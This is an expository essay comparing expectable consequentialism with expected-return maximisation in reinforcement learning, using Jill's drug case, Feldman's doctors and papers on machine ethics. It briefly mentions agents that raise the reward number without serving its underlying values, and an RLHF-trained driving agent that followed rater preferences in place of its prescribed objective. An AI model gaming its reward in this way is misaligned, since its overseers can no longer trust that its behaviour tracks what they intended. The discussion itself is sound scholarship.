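# Expected return in reinforcement learning as a form of expectable consequentialism

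## Expectable consequences and expected return: the two ideas

Expectable consequentialism is the moral theory that the right act is the one whose reasonably expectable consequences are best, whatever actually happens. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its usual goal is to maximize *expected return*, the probability-weighted average of the total reward the program will collect. Both ideas rank actions by averaging over possible outcomes, and several authors hold that reinforcement learning already puts the moral theory into practice. Whether it does depends on where the values and probabilities in each average come from.

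### Plain, expectable and reasonable consequentialism

Consequentialism holds that only consequences count in morality. The consequences of an act are everything it brings about, including the act itself. Consequentialists can disagree about which consequences are good. One may count only happiness, while another may count freedom or the survival of the species. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* distinguishes several versions of the view, mostly under its own names because few versions have a standard name.

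According to *plain consequentialism*, the right act is the one, of those available to a person at a given moment, whose actual consequences are best overall, whether or not the person knows what they will be. Suppose someone gives $100 to Malaria Aid, a group praised on the Better Business Bureau's website. The group secretly spreads malaria, and the money pays for an outbreak. Plain consequentialism implies that the gift was wrong. Anyone who would rather judge the donor by what the donor could reasonably have expected has a reason to prefer *expectable consequentialism*, on which the right act is the one whose reasonably expectable consequences are best.

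Plain consequentialism can deal with probabilities as well as certainties, so probability alone doesn't distinguish it from expectable consequentialism. Two coin examples in the same article show why. In one, somebody will bake a cake if an ordinary coin toss comes out a certain way. The person who decides to toss the coin does not control the exact flick of the thumb, so the decision arguably brings about only a 50% chance of a cake. On the usual consequentialist view, that chance is half as good as the cake. A plain consequentialist can accept all this because the chance is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

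The other example replaces the thumb with a machine so precise that the coin lands heads every time. Someone presses the button with no idea whether the machine always yields heads or always yields tails. The objective chance of heads is 100%, but its *epistemic probability*, how likely it is given that person's evidence, is 50%. Expectable consequentialism uses epistemic probabilities, so a good result with a 50% epistemic probability counts half as much as the same result would if it were certain.

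Expectable consequentialism has the odd implication that a thoughtless, selfish act can be right. In one example, a caller from Tuberculosis Aid hands a householder a pamphlet that explains the group's evil plans on page 2. The householder assumes that the group fights tuberculosis but doesn't care, and gives nothing without opening the pamphlet. The theory counts this refusal as right because a reasonable estimate of the consequences would have involved at least a glance through the pamphlet, and would have favoured giving nothing. *Reasonable consequentialism* avoids this result by also requiring the agent to have reached a reasonable conclusion about the consequences before acting. The encyclopedia's definitions of the two theories differ mainly in that the first uses "expectable" and the second "expected".

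Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, describes two doctors whose cases show why that suffix matters. One has been drinking, keeps botching the calculation, and finally hands over the first bottle in a drawer of free samples. By luck, it is the treatment that the evidence in the doctor's manuals favours. The other checks every sum twice, but a burst of solar radiation makes the pocket calculator malfunction, and the doctor prescribes a treatment that the evidence does not favour. Feldman uses the two cases against a principle about blame, but they also show how theories of rightness differ. Under expectable consequentialism, the drunk doctor acted rightly and the careful one wrongly. Under reasonable consequentialism, the drunk doctor acted wrongly and the careful one plausibly acted rightly.

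### Actual, evidence-relative and belief-relative standards

These theories rest on a choice about whether to judge an act by the facts, the evidence, or the agent's own beliefs. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, calls an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what they have reason to believe. On Parfit's account, the objective notion comes first in theory but has little practical importance, because agents cannot distinguish the truth from what they have reason to believe, and so cannot aim at one rather than the other.

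The word "subjective" is ambiguous here, because other philosophers use it for what the agent in fact believes, reasonably or not. Parfit's later terms are clearer. According to *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine, an act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs were true, and in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe and those beliefs were true. Plain consequentialism is fact-relative because it judges acts by their actual consequences, while expectable consequentialism is evidence-relative.

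The three standards can require different actions in the same case. *Living with Uncertainty*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Michael Zimmerman's book of the same name, describes a physician, Jill, who must choose among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be best, and the available evidence indicates that C would be best. Jill should therefore prescribe A under an actual-consequence standard, B under a belief-relative standard, and C under an evidence-relative standard.

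Each standard has its defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the runaway dies. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, but blamelessly. David Cummiskey, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), finds this counterintuitive because calling an act wrong implies that somebody deserves blame for it. His example is a rescuer who saves a drowning infant who grows up to be the next Hitler. A third option is to say that "right" has two senses, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls dual consequentialism. In its example, a doctor prescribes the pill that any responsible doctor would choose, but it harms the patient, who has a rare and previously unknown virus, so the prescription was objectively wrong but morally right.

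Another objection to belief-relative standards is that they excuse people too easily. Parfit writes that unreasonable beliefs "cannot justify" the acts that follow from them. Zimmerman's reviewer imagines a scholar who has an unjustified bias against a colleague and sincerely believes that the right thing to do is to write an inaccurate and inflammatory review of the colleague's book. Under a belief-relative standard, the scholar is then obliged to write it.

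The evidence-relative standard avoids that complaint but raises the question of what counts as an agent's evidence. The householder with the pamphlet was holding the decisive evidence but had not read it. Zimmerman, who defends an evidence-relative view, concedes about the notion of available evidence that "I have little to say by way of clarifying this crucial concept", and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews treats this gap as a serious drawback. Some cases are clear enough. In another of the Stanford encyclopedia's examples, Bob feeds his children a hamburger that has gone bad, which he would easily have noticed had he paid attention. Bob's son Don, who does not know that rotten meat makes people ill, feeds some to his little sister. Bob could have foreseen the harm. Don could not, although a better-informed person in the kitchen could have. An agent's evidence therefore includes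 more than the agent has noticed, but it does not include everything that someone else knows.

### The drug case

The review's version of the drug case comes from one the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. In Feldman's version, Dr. Jill has a patient, John, with a nasty disease. Treatment B is sure to cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. One of treatments A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill does not know which is which. Feldman assigns +100 to the complete cure, +75 to the cure with side effects, −50 to no treatment and −100 to death.

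To compare the options, Jill can use *expected utility*, or expected value. It has nothing to do with how much value anybody expects in the everyday sense. For each possible outcome $O_i$ of an act $a$, take the value of the outcome, multiply it by the probability of that outcome given the act, and add up the products:

$$EV(a) = \sum_i \Pr(O_i \mid a)\, V(O_i)$$

With even odds, A and C each come out at 0 and B at 75.

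A milder version, in which no drug kills, is easier to extend. Jill cannot distinguish between two equally common types of patient. Drug A is worth 100 to a patient of type 1 and nothing to a patient of type 2, and drug C is the reverse. Drug B is worth 80 to both.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Expectable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

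Under expectable consequentialism, Jill should prescribe B. Plain consequentialism makes A the right prescription for a patient of type 1 and C for a patient of type 2. Jill can know in advance that B is never right on this view, because another drug would do better by 20 whichever type the patient is.

The case therefore shows that an agent should not always do whatever is most likely to be best. Drugs A and C each have a 50% probability of being the best, while B has none, so following that rule would mean that Jill gambles on A or C. Feldman draws the same lesson from the original numbers. Parfit, in his draft, draws it from a case with the same structure, in which floodwater is rising around ten trapped miners who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing another gate does the opposite,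 and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Parfit concludes that the third gate should be closed, which is subjectively right but certain to be objectively wrong.

These cases also raise a problem for defining "evidence-relative" in terms of what would be wrong if well-supported beliefs were true. Jill's evidence supports the belief that B is second best. If that belief is true, B is wrong according to plain consequentialism, so the evidence-relative verdict would seem to be the same as the one it was meant to replace. An evidence-relative consequentialist has to consider all the probabilities that Jill's evidence supports. Parfit's 1988 draft does this by identifying the subjectively right act as the one with the greatest expected goodness.

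The 50% in the table is an epistemic probability, as in the coin machine case. The patient already has a type, so drug A is already bound to work or fail. Evidence that made type 1 more likely would change the drugs' expected values. If the probability of type 1 is $p$, drug A has an expected value of $100p$, drug C has $100(1-p)$, and drug B stays at 80. B remains the right prescription for any $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, so Jill needs fairly strong evidence before switching to A or C makes sense.

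All three standards use the same formula with different probabilities. Feldman discusses two definitions by Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, one using objective chances and the other using the agent's *credences*, or degrees of belief. Suppose the patient is in fact of type 1, and Jill has become 90% confident of this for no good reason. A then scores highest on both definitions, with 100 using chances and 90 using credences. In this case, B scores highest only with the probabilities that the evidence supports. According to Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, Jackson's own view uses the agent's actual credences, on the ground that whatever guides an act has to be "present to the agent's mind" in some suitable way. The ranking of outcomes comes from the moral theory, not from the agent. In the base case Jill believes what the evidence supports,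 so Jackson and the expectable consequentialist agree on B.

Feldman himself doubts that using expected value makes consequentialism practical. If the problem with actual consequences is that people cannot work them out, expected value makes that problem worse. A real Dr. Jill would face far more than four options. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs listed for the United States. Counting different doses and combinations, Jill would have well over a million alternatives, each with thousands of possible outcomes that need both a value and a probability. She could not finish the calculation in time to save the patient.

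The usual consequentialist reply is that a *criterion* of rightness, which states what makes acts right, need not also be a *decision procedure*, a method that people consciously apply. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. This reply preserves expectable consequentialism as a criterion but does little for anyone who adopted the theory because it looked easier to use, which is the position Feldman attacks. Feldman allows that the calculation can make sense in unusual cases, such as choosing among a few medical treatments with published success rates.

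### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with problems in which someone has already listed the alternatives and assigned numbers to the results. An *agent*, usually a computer program, interacts with an *environment* in steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a *state* $s_t$, takes an *action* $a_t$, and receives a *reward* $r_t$, a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. In chess, the state is the board position and the action is a move. The designer might set the reward at 1 for the move that wins the game and 0 for every other move. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as one game.

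The agent's concern is the total over the episode, since a move that earns nothing now may win the game later. The *return* from step $t$ onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At $\gamma = 1$, rewards count equally no matter when they arrive. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that arrives two steps from now adds 81 to the return.

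A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Because the policy and the environment may both involve chance, the same starting point can lead to many different returns. Two *value functions* average over them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,] \qquad\qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

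The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the probability-weighted average over everything that may happen while the agent follows $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Averaging $Q^\pi$ over the policy's action probabilities gives $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$. Both values depend on the policy. For example, a chess sacrifice may have a much higher value for a player who can follow it up than for one who can't. Outside toy problems, nobody knows these values exactly, so the agent has to learn estimates of them from experience.

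Training also needs a score for the policy as a whole. If $d$ is the distribution from which training episodes draw their starting states, that score is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim d}\,[\,V^\pi(s_0)\,]$$

This is the expected return, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to maximize it. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase $J$, typically over very many episodes.

Jill's choice is about the smallest problem that fits this scheme. Each episode has one step. The training process draws a patient, who is of type 1 half the time and of type 2 half the time. The agent sees the symptoms, $x$, which are the same for both types, so $x$ has to play the part of the state even though it leaves out the fact that matters most. The agent prescribes A, B or C, the reward is the corresponding entry in the table, and the episode ends. With no later rewards the discount factor drops out.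 The value of each drug does not depend on the policy either, because nothing follows the prescription:

$$Q(x,A) = \tfrac12 \cdot 100 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 50, \qquad Q(x,B) = 80, \qquad Q(x,C) = 50$$

The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = 50\,\pi(A \mid x) + 80\,\pi(B \mid x) + 50\,\pi(C \mid x)$$

An agent that picks among the drugs uniformly at random scores 60. The best policy that depends only on $x$ prescribes B every time and scores 80. An agent that could see each patient's type would score 100, which no such policy can do. Each $1/2$ in the formula for $Q(x,A)$ is the frequency with which the training process draws one type of patient, whereas the 50% in Jill's reasoning is a probability given her evidence. The two are equal in this example by stipulation.

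## The claim that reinforcement learning already puts the theory into practice

Writers who connect reinforcement learning with consequentialism rarely single out the expectable version. Most discuss consequentialism in general or utilitarianism, its best-known form, which usually measures outcomes by total well-being. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) makes the strongest claim, that reinforcement learning "smuggles in" hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Others make narrower claims about a shared equation or which moral theory is easiest to program. These differences matter because a shared equation guarantees very little about what a trained agent will do.

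### Reward in the place of pleasure

Roff starts from the problem that utilitarians cannot define the good in terms of itself. They need some non-moral sign of it, and the classical choice is pleasure. In reinforcement learning, reward fills that role. Roff quotes the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which treats values as predictions of reward: "Without rewards there could be no values". The utilitarian and the trained agent both estimate how much pleasure or reward each available act will lead to, and take the act with the most. In both cases the standard also comes from outside. A chess program, for example, cannot change its goal from winning to losing.

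The comparison with pleasure is the weakest part of this argument. A reward is a number, and a designer can attach it to anything a computer can measure. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, used one standard learning algorithm for three branches of ethics, changing the reward and some training settings. Each time, a simulated drone had to find a route across a 20-by-20 grid. For disaster relief, which they treated as a utilitarian problem, the reward depended on the deaths, disruption and economic damage that a statistical model predicted for each square. For ecocentrism, which extends moral concern to whole ecosystems, it depended on how far the drone would disturb the local wildlife. For healthcare ethics, it depended on the delay in getting a defibrillator to a patient. Nothing in the algorithm favours pleasure over ecosystems. And if reward were the agent's own pleasure, an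 agent that maximized it would be an egoist, whereas a utilitarian has to count everyone's pleasure.

Reinforcement learning still shares the theory's commitment to judging acts by their outcomes. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, writes that using rewards to instil ethical behaviour tends to "align naturally with a consequentialist account", because the designer steers the agent by putting numbers on what its actions lead to. The thesis gives the example of a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and drown unless the robot rescues them, and the robot may also knock people off the bridge. A designer can attach a penalty to knocking someone in and a reward to a rescue. If one person is drowning and another is standing in the way, the robot will push past when the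 expected reward for the rescue outweighs the expected penalty, so the designer settles the dilemma in advance by choosing the two numbers.

Dargasz regards this as a limitation. Reward-based methods can implement a moral theory only if someone can restate it as a ranking of outcomes, and philosophers dispute whether every theory allows that. The defibrillator drone shows how much a restatement can leave out. Its reward tracked only the delay, while healthcare ethics commonly works with four principles: doing no harm, doing good, respecting the patient's autonomy and treating people equally.

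Other recent authors classify the methods similarly. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes consequentialism as the most straightforward starting point for putting ethics into a program, and adds that real decisions involve uncertainty and therefore call for expected utility. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) associate reward design with consequentialism and hard constraints with *deontology*, the family of theories based on duties and rules. They criticize the consequentialist approach, arguing that a single number hides the trade-offs between the values that went into it, and that an agent may find ways to raise the number without serving any of those values.

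### The shared equations

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, give the comparison its most exact form. They write act consequentialism, which judges each act separately, as

$$a^* = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(c \mid a)}[\,v(c)\,]$$

Here $a^*$ is the best act in the set $\mathcal{A}$ of available acts, $c$ stands for consequences, $v$ for their value, and $p(c \mid a)$ for their probability given the act. Card and Smith then divide the future into steps and add a discount factor, which they regard as convenient but not as something consequentialism requires. *Rule consequentialism* tells people to follow the set of rules that would have the best overall results. Treating a set of rules as a policy $\pi$, they write it as

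$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, the policy supplies each action, and the world supplies each new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. With a reward in place of $v$, this is the expected return. Card and Smith note a "striking resemblance" to reinforcement learning. They add that, with a finite set of states and actions, the equation is equivalent to a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of the problems that reinforcement learning addresses. In such a process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

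So the equation that matches reinforcement learning is the one for rule consequentialism, although Roff compares the trained agent to an act utilitarian. Jill faces the same symptoms every time and makes one decision per patient, so act and rule consequentialism lead to the same choice in her case.

The probabilities are a bigger obstacle. Card and Smith deliberately begin from an objective standpoint, where $p$ is the true probability "according to the universe". For the coin machine that always lands heads, $p$ would be 100%, whatever the person at the button has reason to believe. On this reading, both equations state plain consequentialism with room for objective chance. Expectable consequentialism appears later in the paper as the "subjective" interpretation, on which people should do whatever they have reason to believe will produce the best consequences. Card and Smith object first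 that it ignores the effort of working out which act is best, although spending that effort is itself an act, and second that it seems to excuse anyone who has a poor model of the world. The second objection resembles Parfit's about unreasonable beliefs, and applies mainly to belief-relative standards.

Roff comes closer to the expectable version. Roff reports the view that moral judgments should go by foreseeable outcomes, because people can predict the results of their decisions but cannot calculate the actual results of every one. Roff argues that this view fits reinforcement learning "both conceptually and mathematically", because the agent works with estimates of future reward and revises them as results come in. The fit is real but limited, because an agent can act on an estimate that its evidence does not support, in which case it meets at most a belief-relative standard.

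A designer can also accept the formal resemblance without putting morality into the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, interpreted over Markov decision processes. The agent maximizes a quantity that represents its mission, such as getting quickly from one place to another, and the utilitarian logic expresses the constraints on how it may do so.

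### Beliefs about a hidden state

Jill cannot see a patient's type, and an ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent does see the state. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, use a version that drops this assumption, the *partially observable* Markov decision process. The agent receives observations that may reveal something about the hidden state, and starts with a belief $b$ that gives each possible state a probability. The value of a policy is then

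$$\sum_s b(s)\, V^\pi(s)$$

For Jill, $b$ gives each type a probability of one half, and always prescribing B has a value of 80. Abel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. They make the correct ethical standard part of the hidden state, so the agent can be uncertain about what is good as well as about what will happen. They don't describe their proposal as consequentialist.

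One of their examples, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing people is. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical and then act on the answer. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Without asking, baking has an expected value of 0.5 and killing has 1.5. Asking first has $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 2$, so the agent asks. Abel and colleagues rightly call this sensible. However, without a companion to ask, the same calculation would have the agent kill three people on a 50% chance that this is ethical. A penalty of 3 for killing wrongly would reduce the expected value of killing to zero, so the alarming result comes from the values assigned to the outcomes, not from averaging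 them.

In Abel and colleagues' other example, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Going through the fire is worth 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if the owner prefers the robot. A longer route is worth 5.7 either way. Asking first costs 0.5, so without discounting it is worth 6.0 if the owner prefers the object and 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. By their own figures, that is wrong at even odds, where asking is worth 5.6 and the long route 5.7. Asking is best only if the robot is between 62.5% and about 97% confident that the owner prefers the object. The right act therefore depends on the robot's starting belief, which somebody has to supply, and expectable consequentialism also requires that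 the evidence support that belief.

### Counting the consequentialists

For their literature review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 on reinforcement learning and machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. They sorted the papers by moral theory. Most papers didn't state one, so they counted a paper as consequentialist by default if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms. The review therefore may not show how widely researchers treat reinforcement learning as consequentialist.

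They list eleven papers as consequentialist (one of them twice), twelve as deontological, four as based on virtue ethics and thirteen as based on the values of human experts. Five more have no specified theory, and a couple of papers appear in two groups.

The default makes the count of eleven consequentialist papers hard to interpret. Some of them do have a moral theory in view, such as Samantha Krening's paper on a common learning algorithm "as a model of utilitarianism". Others may be there only because they mention no rules. The reviewers also applied the default inconsistently, since it would have made the five unspecified papers consequentialist too. In their example of a deontological paper, the researchers encode social norms and then have the agent maximize a utility function. Anyone who thinks that maximizing expected return is enough to make an agent consequentialist would have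 to count such papers as consequentialist too. One team published four papers on a "public civility game", in which agents learn to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. The review classifies two of them as consequentialist and two as deontological.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, write that much of this work seems to be based on the idea that moral good and evil are further goals a user can specify, so a designer can express them in a reward function and leave the rest to standard techniques. They call this idea sensible but very general, and complain that researchers often lack clear criteria for calling an agent's behaviour moral.

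### Matching the parts

A comparison of the separate parts of the two ideas shows where they fit and where they don't.

| | Expectable consequentialism | Reinforcement learning | Jill's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The acts available to the agent | The set of actions | Drugs A, B and C |
| Outcomes | Everything the act brings about | States and rewards in the rest of the episode | What the drug does for the patient |
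| Value of outcomes | How good they are, according to a theory of the good | The return | 100, 80 or 0 |
| Probabilities | Epistemic probabilities | How often each outcome follows an action in training | One half for each type |
| Evidence | Whatever bears on what the agent has reason to believe | The current observation and the effects of past episodes on the network | The symptoms and earlier patients |
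| Choice | The act with the highest expected value is right | Training moves the policy towards a higher expected return | Drug B |

The options fit well once a designer has listed them, but the outcomes fit less well because consequences continue after an episode ends. Jill's episode ends when she prescribes. If drug B were an antibiotic that bred resistant bacteria, the return would not include the harm to later patients unless the designer built it into the reward.

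In the moral theory, the evidence determines the probabilities, whereas in reinforcement learning the environment has its own probabilities and experience is a sample from them. Abel and colleagues note that the learner typically receives the list of states and actions, the discount factor and sometimes the reward function, and has to discover the rest by acting. With enough episodes, its estimates may come close to the frequencies in training, but those frequencies may not match the probabilities that the evidence about the next patient supports.

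The last row compares a standard with a process, so the encyclopedia's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure applies here too. Roff argues that the two tend to merge in utilitarianism, and that the most coherent approach uses both together. Reinforcement learning can keep them separate. The expected return can serve as the criterion during training, while the finished network maps symptoms directly to a prescription without calculating an expected value.

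### Same formula, same acts, same reasons

The claim that reinforcement learning puts the theory into practice can mean that the two share a formula, that trained agents do what is right under the theory, or that they do it for the theory's reasons. A variant of Jill's case separates these meanings. Suppose that a clinic trains a prescribing program on the commissions it earns from manufacturers. Drug B pays 30 and drugs A and C pay 10 each, whatever happens to the patient, so the program learns to prescribe B every time. This maximizes expected return and gives every patient the drug that is right under expectable consequentialism, but the patients' prospects play no part in the choice. If the commission on drug A rises to 40 and the clinic retrains the program, it will switch to A. It will still maximize expected return, but the prescription will be wrong under the theory, because the expected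 value to the patient is 50 with A and 80 with B.

A shared formula requires only that someone can describe the decision as a choice among listed actions, with probabilities for the outcomes and values that add up over time. Card and Smith establish this much, and most of Roff's argument supports it. The formula fits the commission program with either set of commissions, so fitting it cannot be what makes an agent moral. Knoks and Slavkovik describe such agents as rational in the narrow sense that they efficiently reach the goals people specify.

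For the agent's acts to be right, the reward has to rank outcomes as the moral theory does, the probabilities in training have to match those that the agent's evidence supports, and training has to find the policy with the highest expected return. Small departures from these conditions may not matter. For example, drug B is best for Jill at any probability of type 1 between 0.2 and 0.8, so training on a population that is 70% type 1 would still lead to the right prescription. Errors can also cancel out, as they happened to under the first set of commissions.

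An agent can be trained to maximize expected reward and still fail to make the choices utilitarianism prescribes, as an experiment with self-driving cars shows. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people's judgments of the agent's behaviour supply the reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) reports on an agent trained this way under a utilitarian framework, which required it to minimize casualties. After two million steps of training, it made the prescribed choice in only 42.5% of tests. In about half of the scenarios, it chose self-sacrifice over the option with the fewest casualties, because the human raters, who weren't utilitarians, responded well to self-sacrifice. More direct supervision raised its accuracy to a peak of 90.3%. Roff would add that even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the agent ought to act that way, since a policy can be optimal for a given reward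 without carrying "any moral weight".

Acting for the right reasons is more demanding still. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Someone who gives because people are dying responds fittingly to the situation, while someone who gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes does not. The commission program resembles the second donor. Dargasz wants artificial agents to respond to the right reasons, as the first donor does, and has the delivery robot learn explicit reasons from corrective feedback, for example that a drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue. In the thesis, a rule-based program gives this feedback in place of a moral authority such as a group of stakeholders. The robot infers its obligations from these reasons and has to act on those obligations.

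Under expectable consequentialism, the corresponding reason for an act is that its expectable consequences are best. A trained agent could act for that reason only if it contained an estimate of the consequences, the estimate concerned the patient's health rather than something that merely correlated with it in training, and the estimate led to the prescription. Roff is doubtful about such agents, which find correlations between actions and rewards by trial and error and have little grasp of the overall goal.

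Expectable consequentialism requires neither a reasonable estimate nor concern for the patient, which is why Feldman's drunk doctor acted rightly under it. Reasonable consequentialism requires a reasonable estimate, but still not concern for the patient. Anyone who holds that reinforcement learning puts expectable consequentialism into practice therefore has to show that trained agents perform the right acts, but not that they do so for the right reasons.

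## What expected return assumes about value, time and risk

Consequentialism leaves open what is good, so it offers little help to a designer who wants a reward to rank outcomes by how good they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who sets speed limits and treats deaths as the bad result. Everyone dies eventually, so a fatal accident adds no deaths to the total. Counting years of life explains why an early death is bad, but it makes a long unhappy life as good as a long happy one.

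The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. This absurd theory still counts as consequentialist on a broad definition, since it judges acts only by their consequences. A program rewarded for every extra goat would put it into practice. Like the commission program, it would be consequentialist in form but would not follow a plausible moral theory, because its reward does not measure how good the outcomes are.

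### Duties written into the reward

A reward can also penalize a kind of act regardless of its consequences. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The "utilitarian" agent's reward was the two players' combined points. The "deontological" agent lost 5 whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received 0, so the points did not affect its reward. Both agents used the same algorithm to maximize their discounted return.

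Maximizing expected return does not seem to make an agent a consequentialist if the agent can do it by following a duty. The usual reply is that an act is one of its own consequences, so defecting against a cooperator can be a bad outcome in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, defining outcomes this broadly is now standard.

The reply doesn't account for every duty. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. On the commonsense view, Abe should keep his promise, even though two broken promises are a worse outcome than one. Consequentialists typically respond by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting, so that Abe gives special weight to his own promise. The deontological agent's reward already depends on who is acting, because only that agent's own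 defections lower it.

Adding up rewards also lets an agent trade one violation of a duty against others. Suppose each violation carries a penalty of 5, and an agent could avoid committing two tomorrow by committing one today. Without discounting, it would commit the violation, because it would lose 5 instead of 10. Someone who regards the duty as a strict constraint would refuse. This conflict doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that always cooperates never incurs the penalty.

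Once the agent has other goals, a large enough gain can also outweigh the penalty for breaking a duty. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested several rewards for a small language model, one of which combined the model's own points with the penalty for defecting against a cooperator. The points in this version were slightly different, and defecting gained the model 1 point whatever the opponent did. In a single round, then, the penalty outweighs the gain from defecting only if it is more than 1 point. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to work out when an action violates a norm, and treats avoiding violations as a separate objective from the agent's task. Neufeld reports that this works regardless of the size of the punishment.

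If any forbidden act can count as a bad outcome, the word "consequentialist" may no longer exclude anything. Other moral theories can be made consequentialist by ranking the outcomes of the acts they permit above the outcomes of the acts they forbid. A designer could do the same with a reward of 1 for permitted acts and 0 for forbidden ones. The philosopher Jamie Dreier concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is empty. Seth Lazar, another philosopher, uses this method to assign numbers to duties, which lets him use decision theory to apply them to cases with imperfect information.

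The recipe has limits. Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that some moral views have no consequentialist equivalent, such as views that allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. An agent choosing from a finite list of actions always has at least one with the highest expected return, so no reward can reproduce such a dilemma.

The order of explanation is a more serious problem. W. D. Ross argued that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. A designer who decides which acts are wrong and then sets the penalties follows Ross's order, not the consequentialist's. The broad definition of outcomes can therefore count the deontological agent as a consequentialist, but then the claim that reinforcement learning is consequentialist becomes nearly trivial. The claim has more content if the reward expresses a judgment about outcomes that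 someone could make before deciding which act is right. The values in Jill's table meet this condition, because they describe what each drug does for the patient.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton has made a much broader claim for reward, known as the *reward hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the claim to 2004, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

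Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis fits. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express these preferences if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

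1. Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
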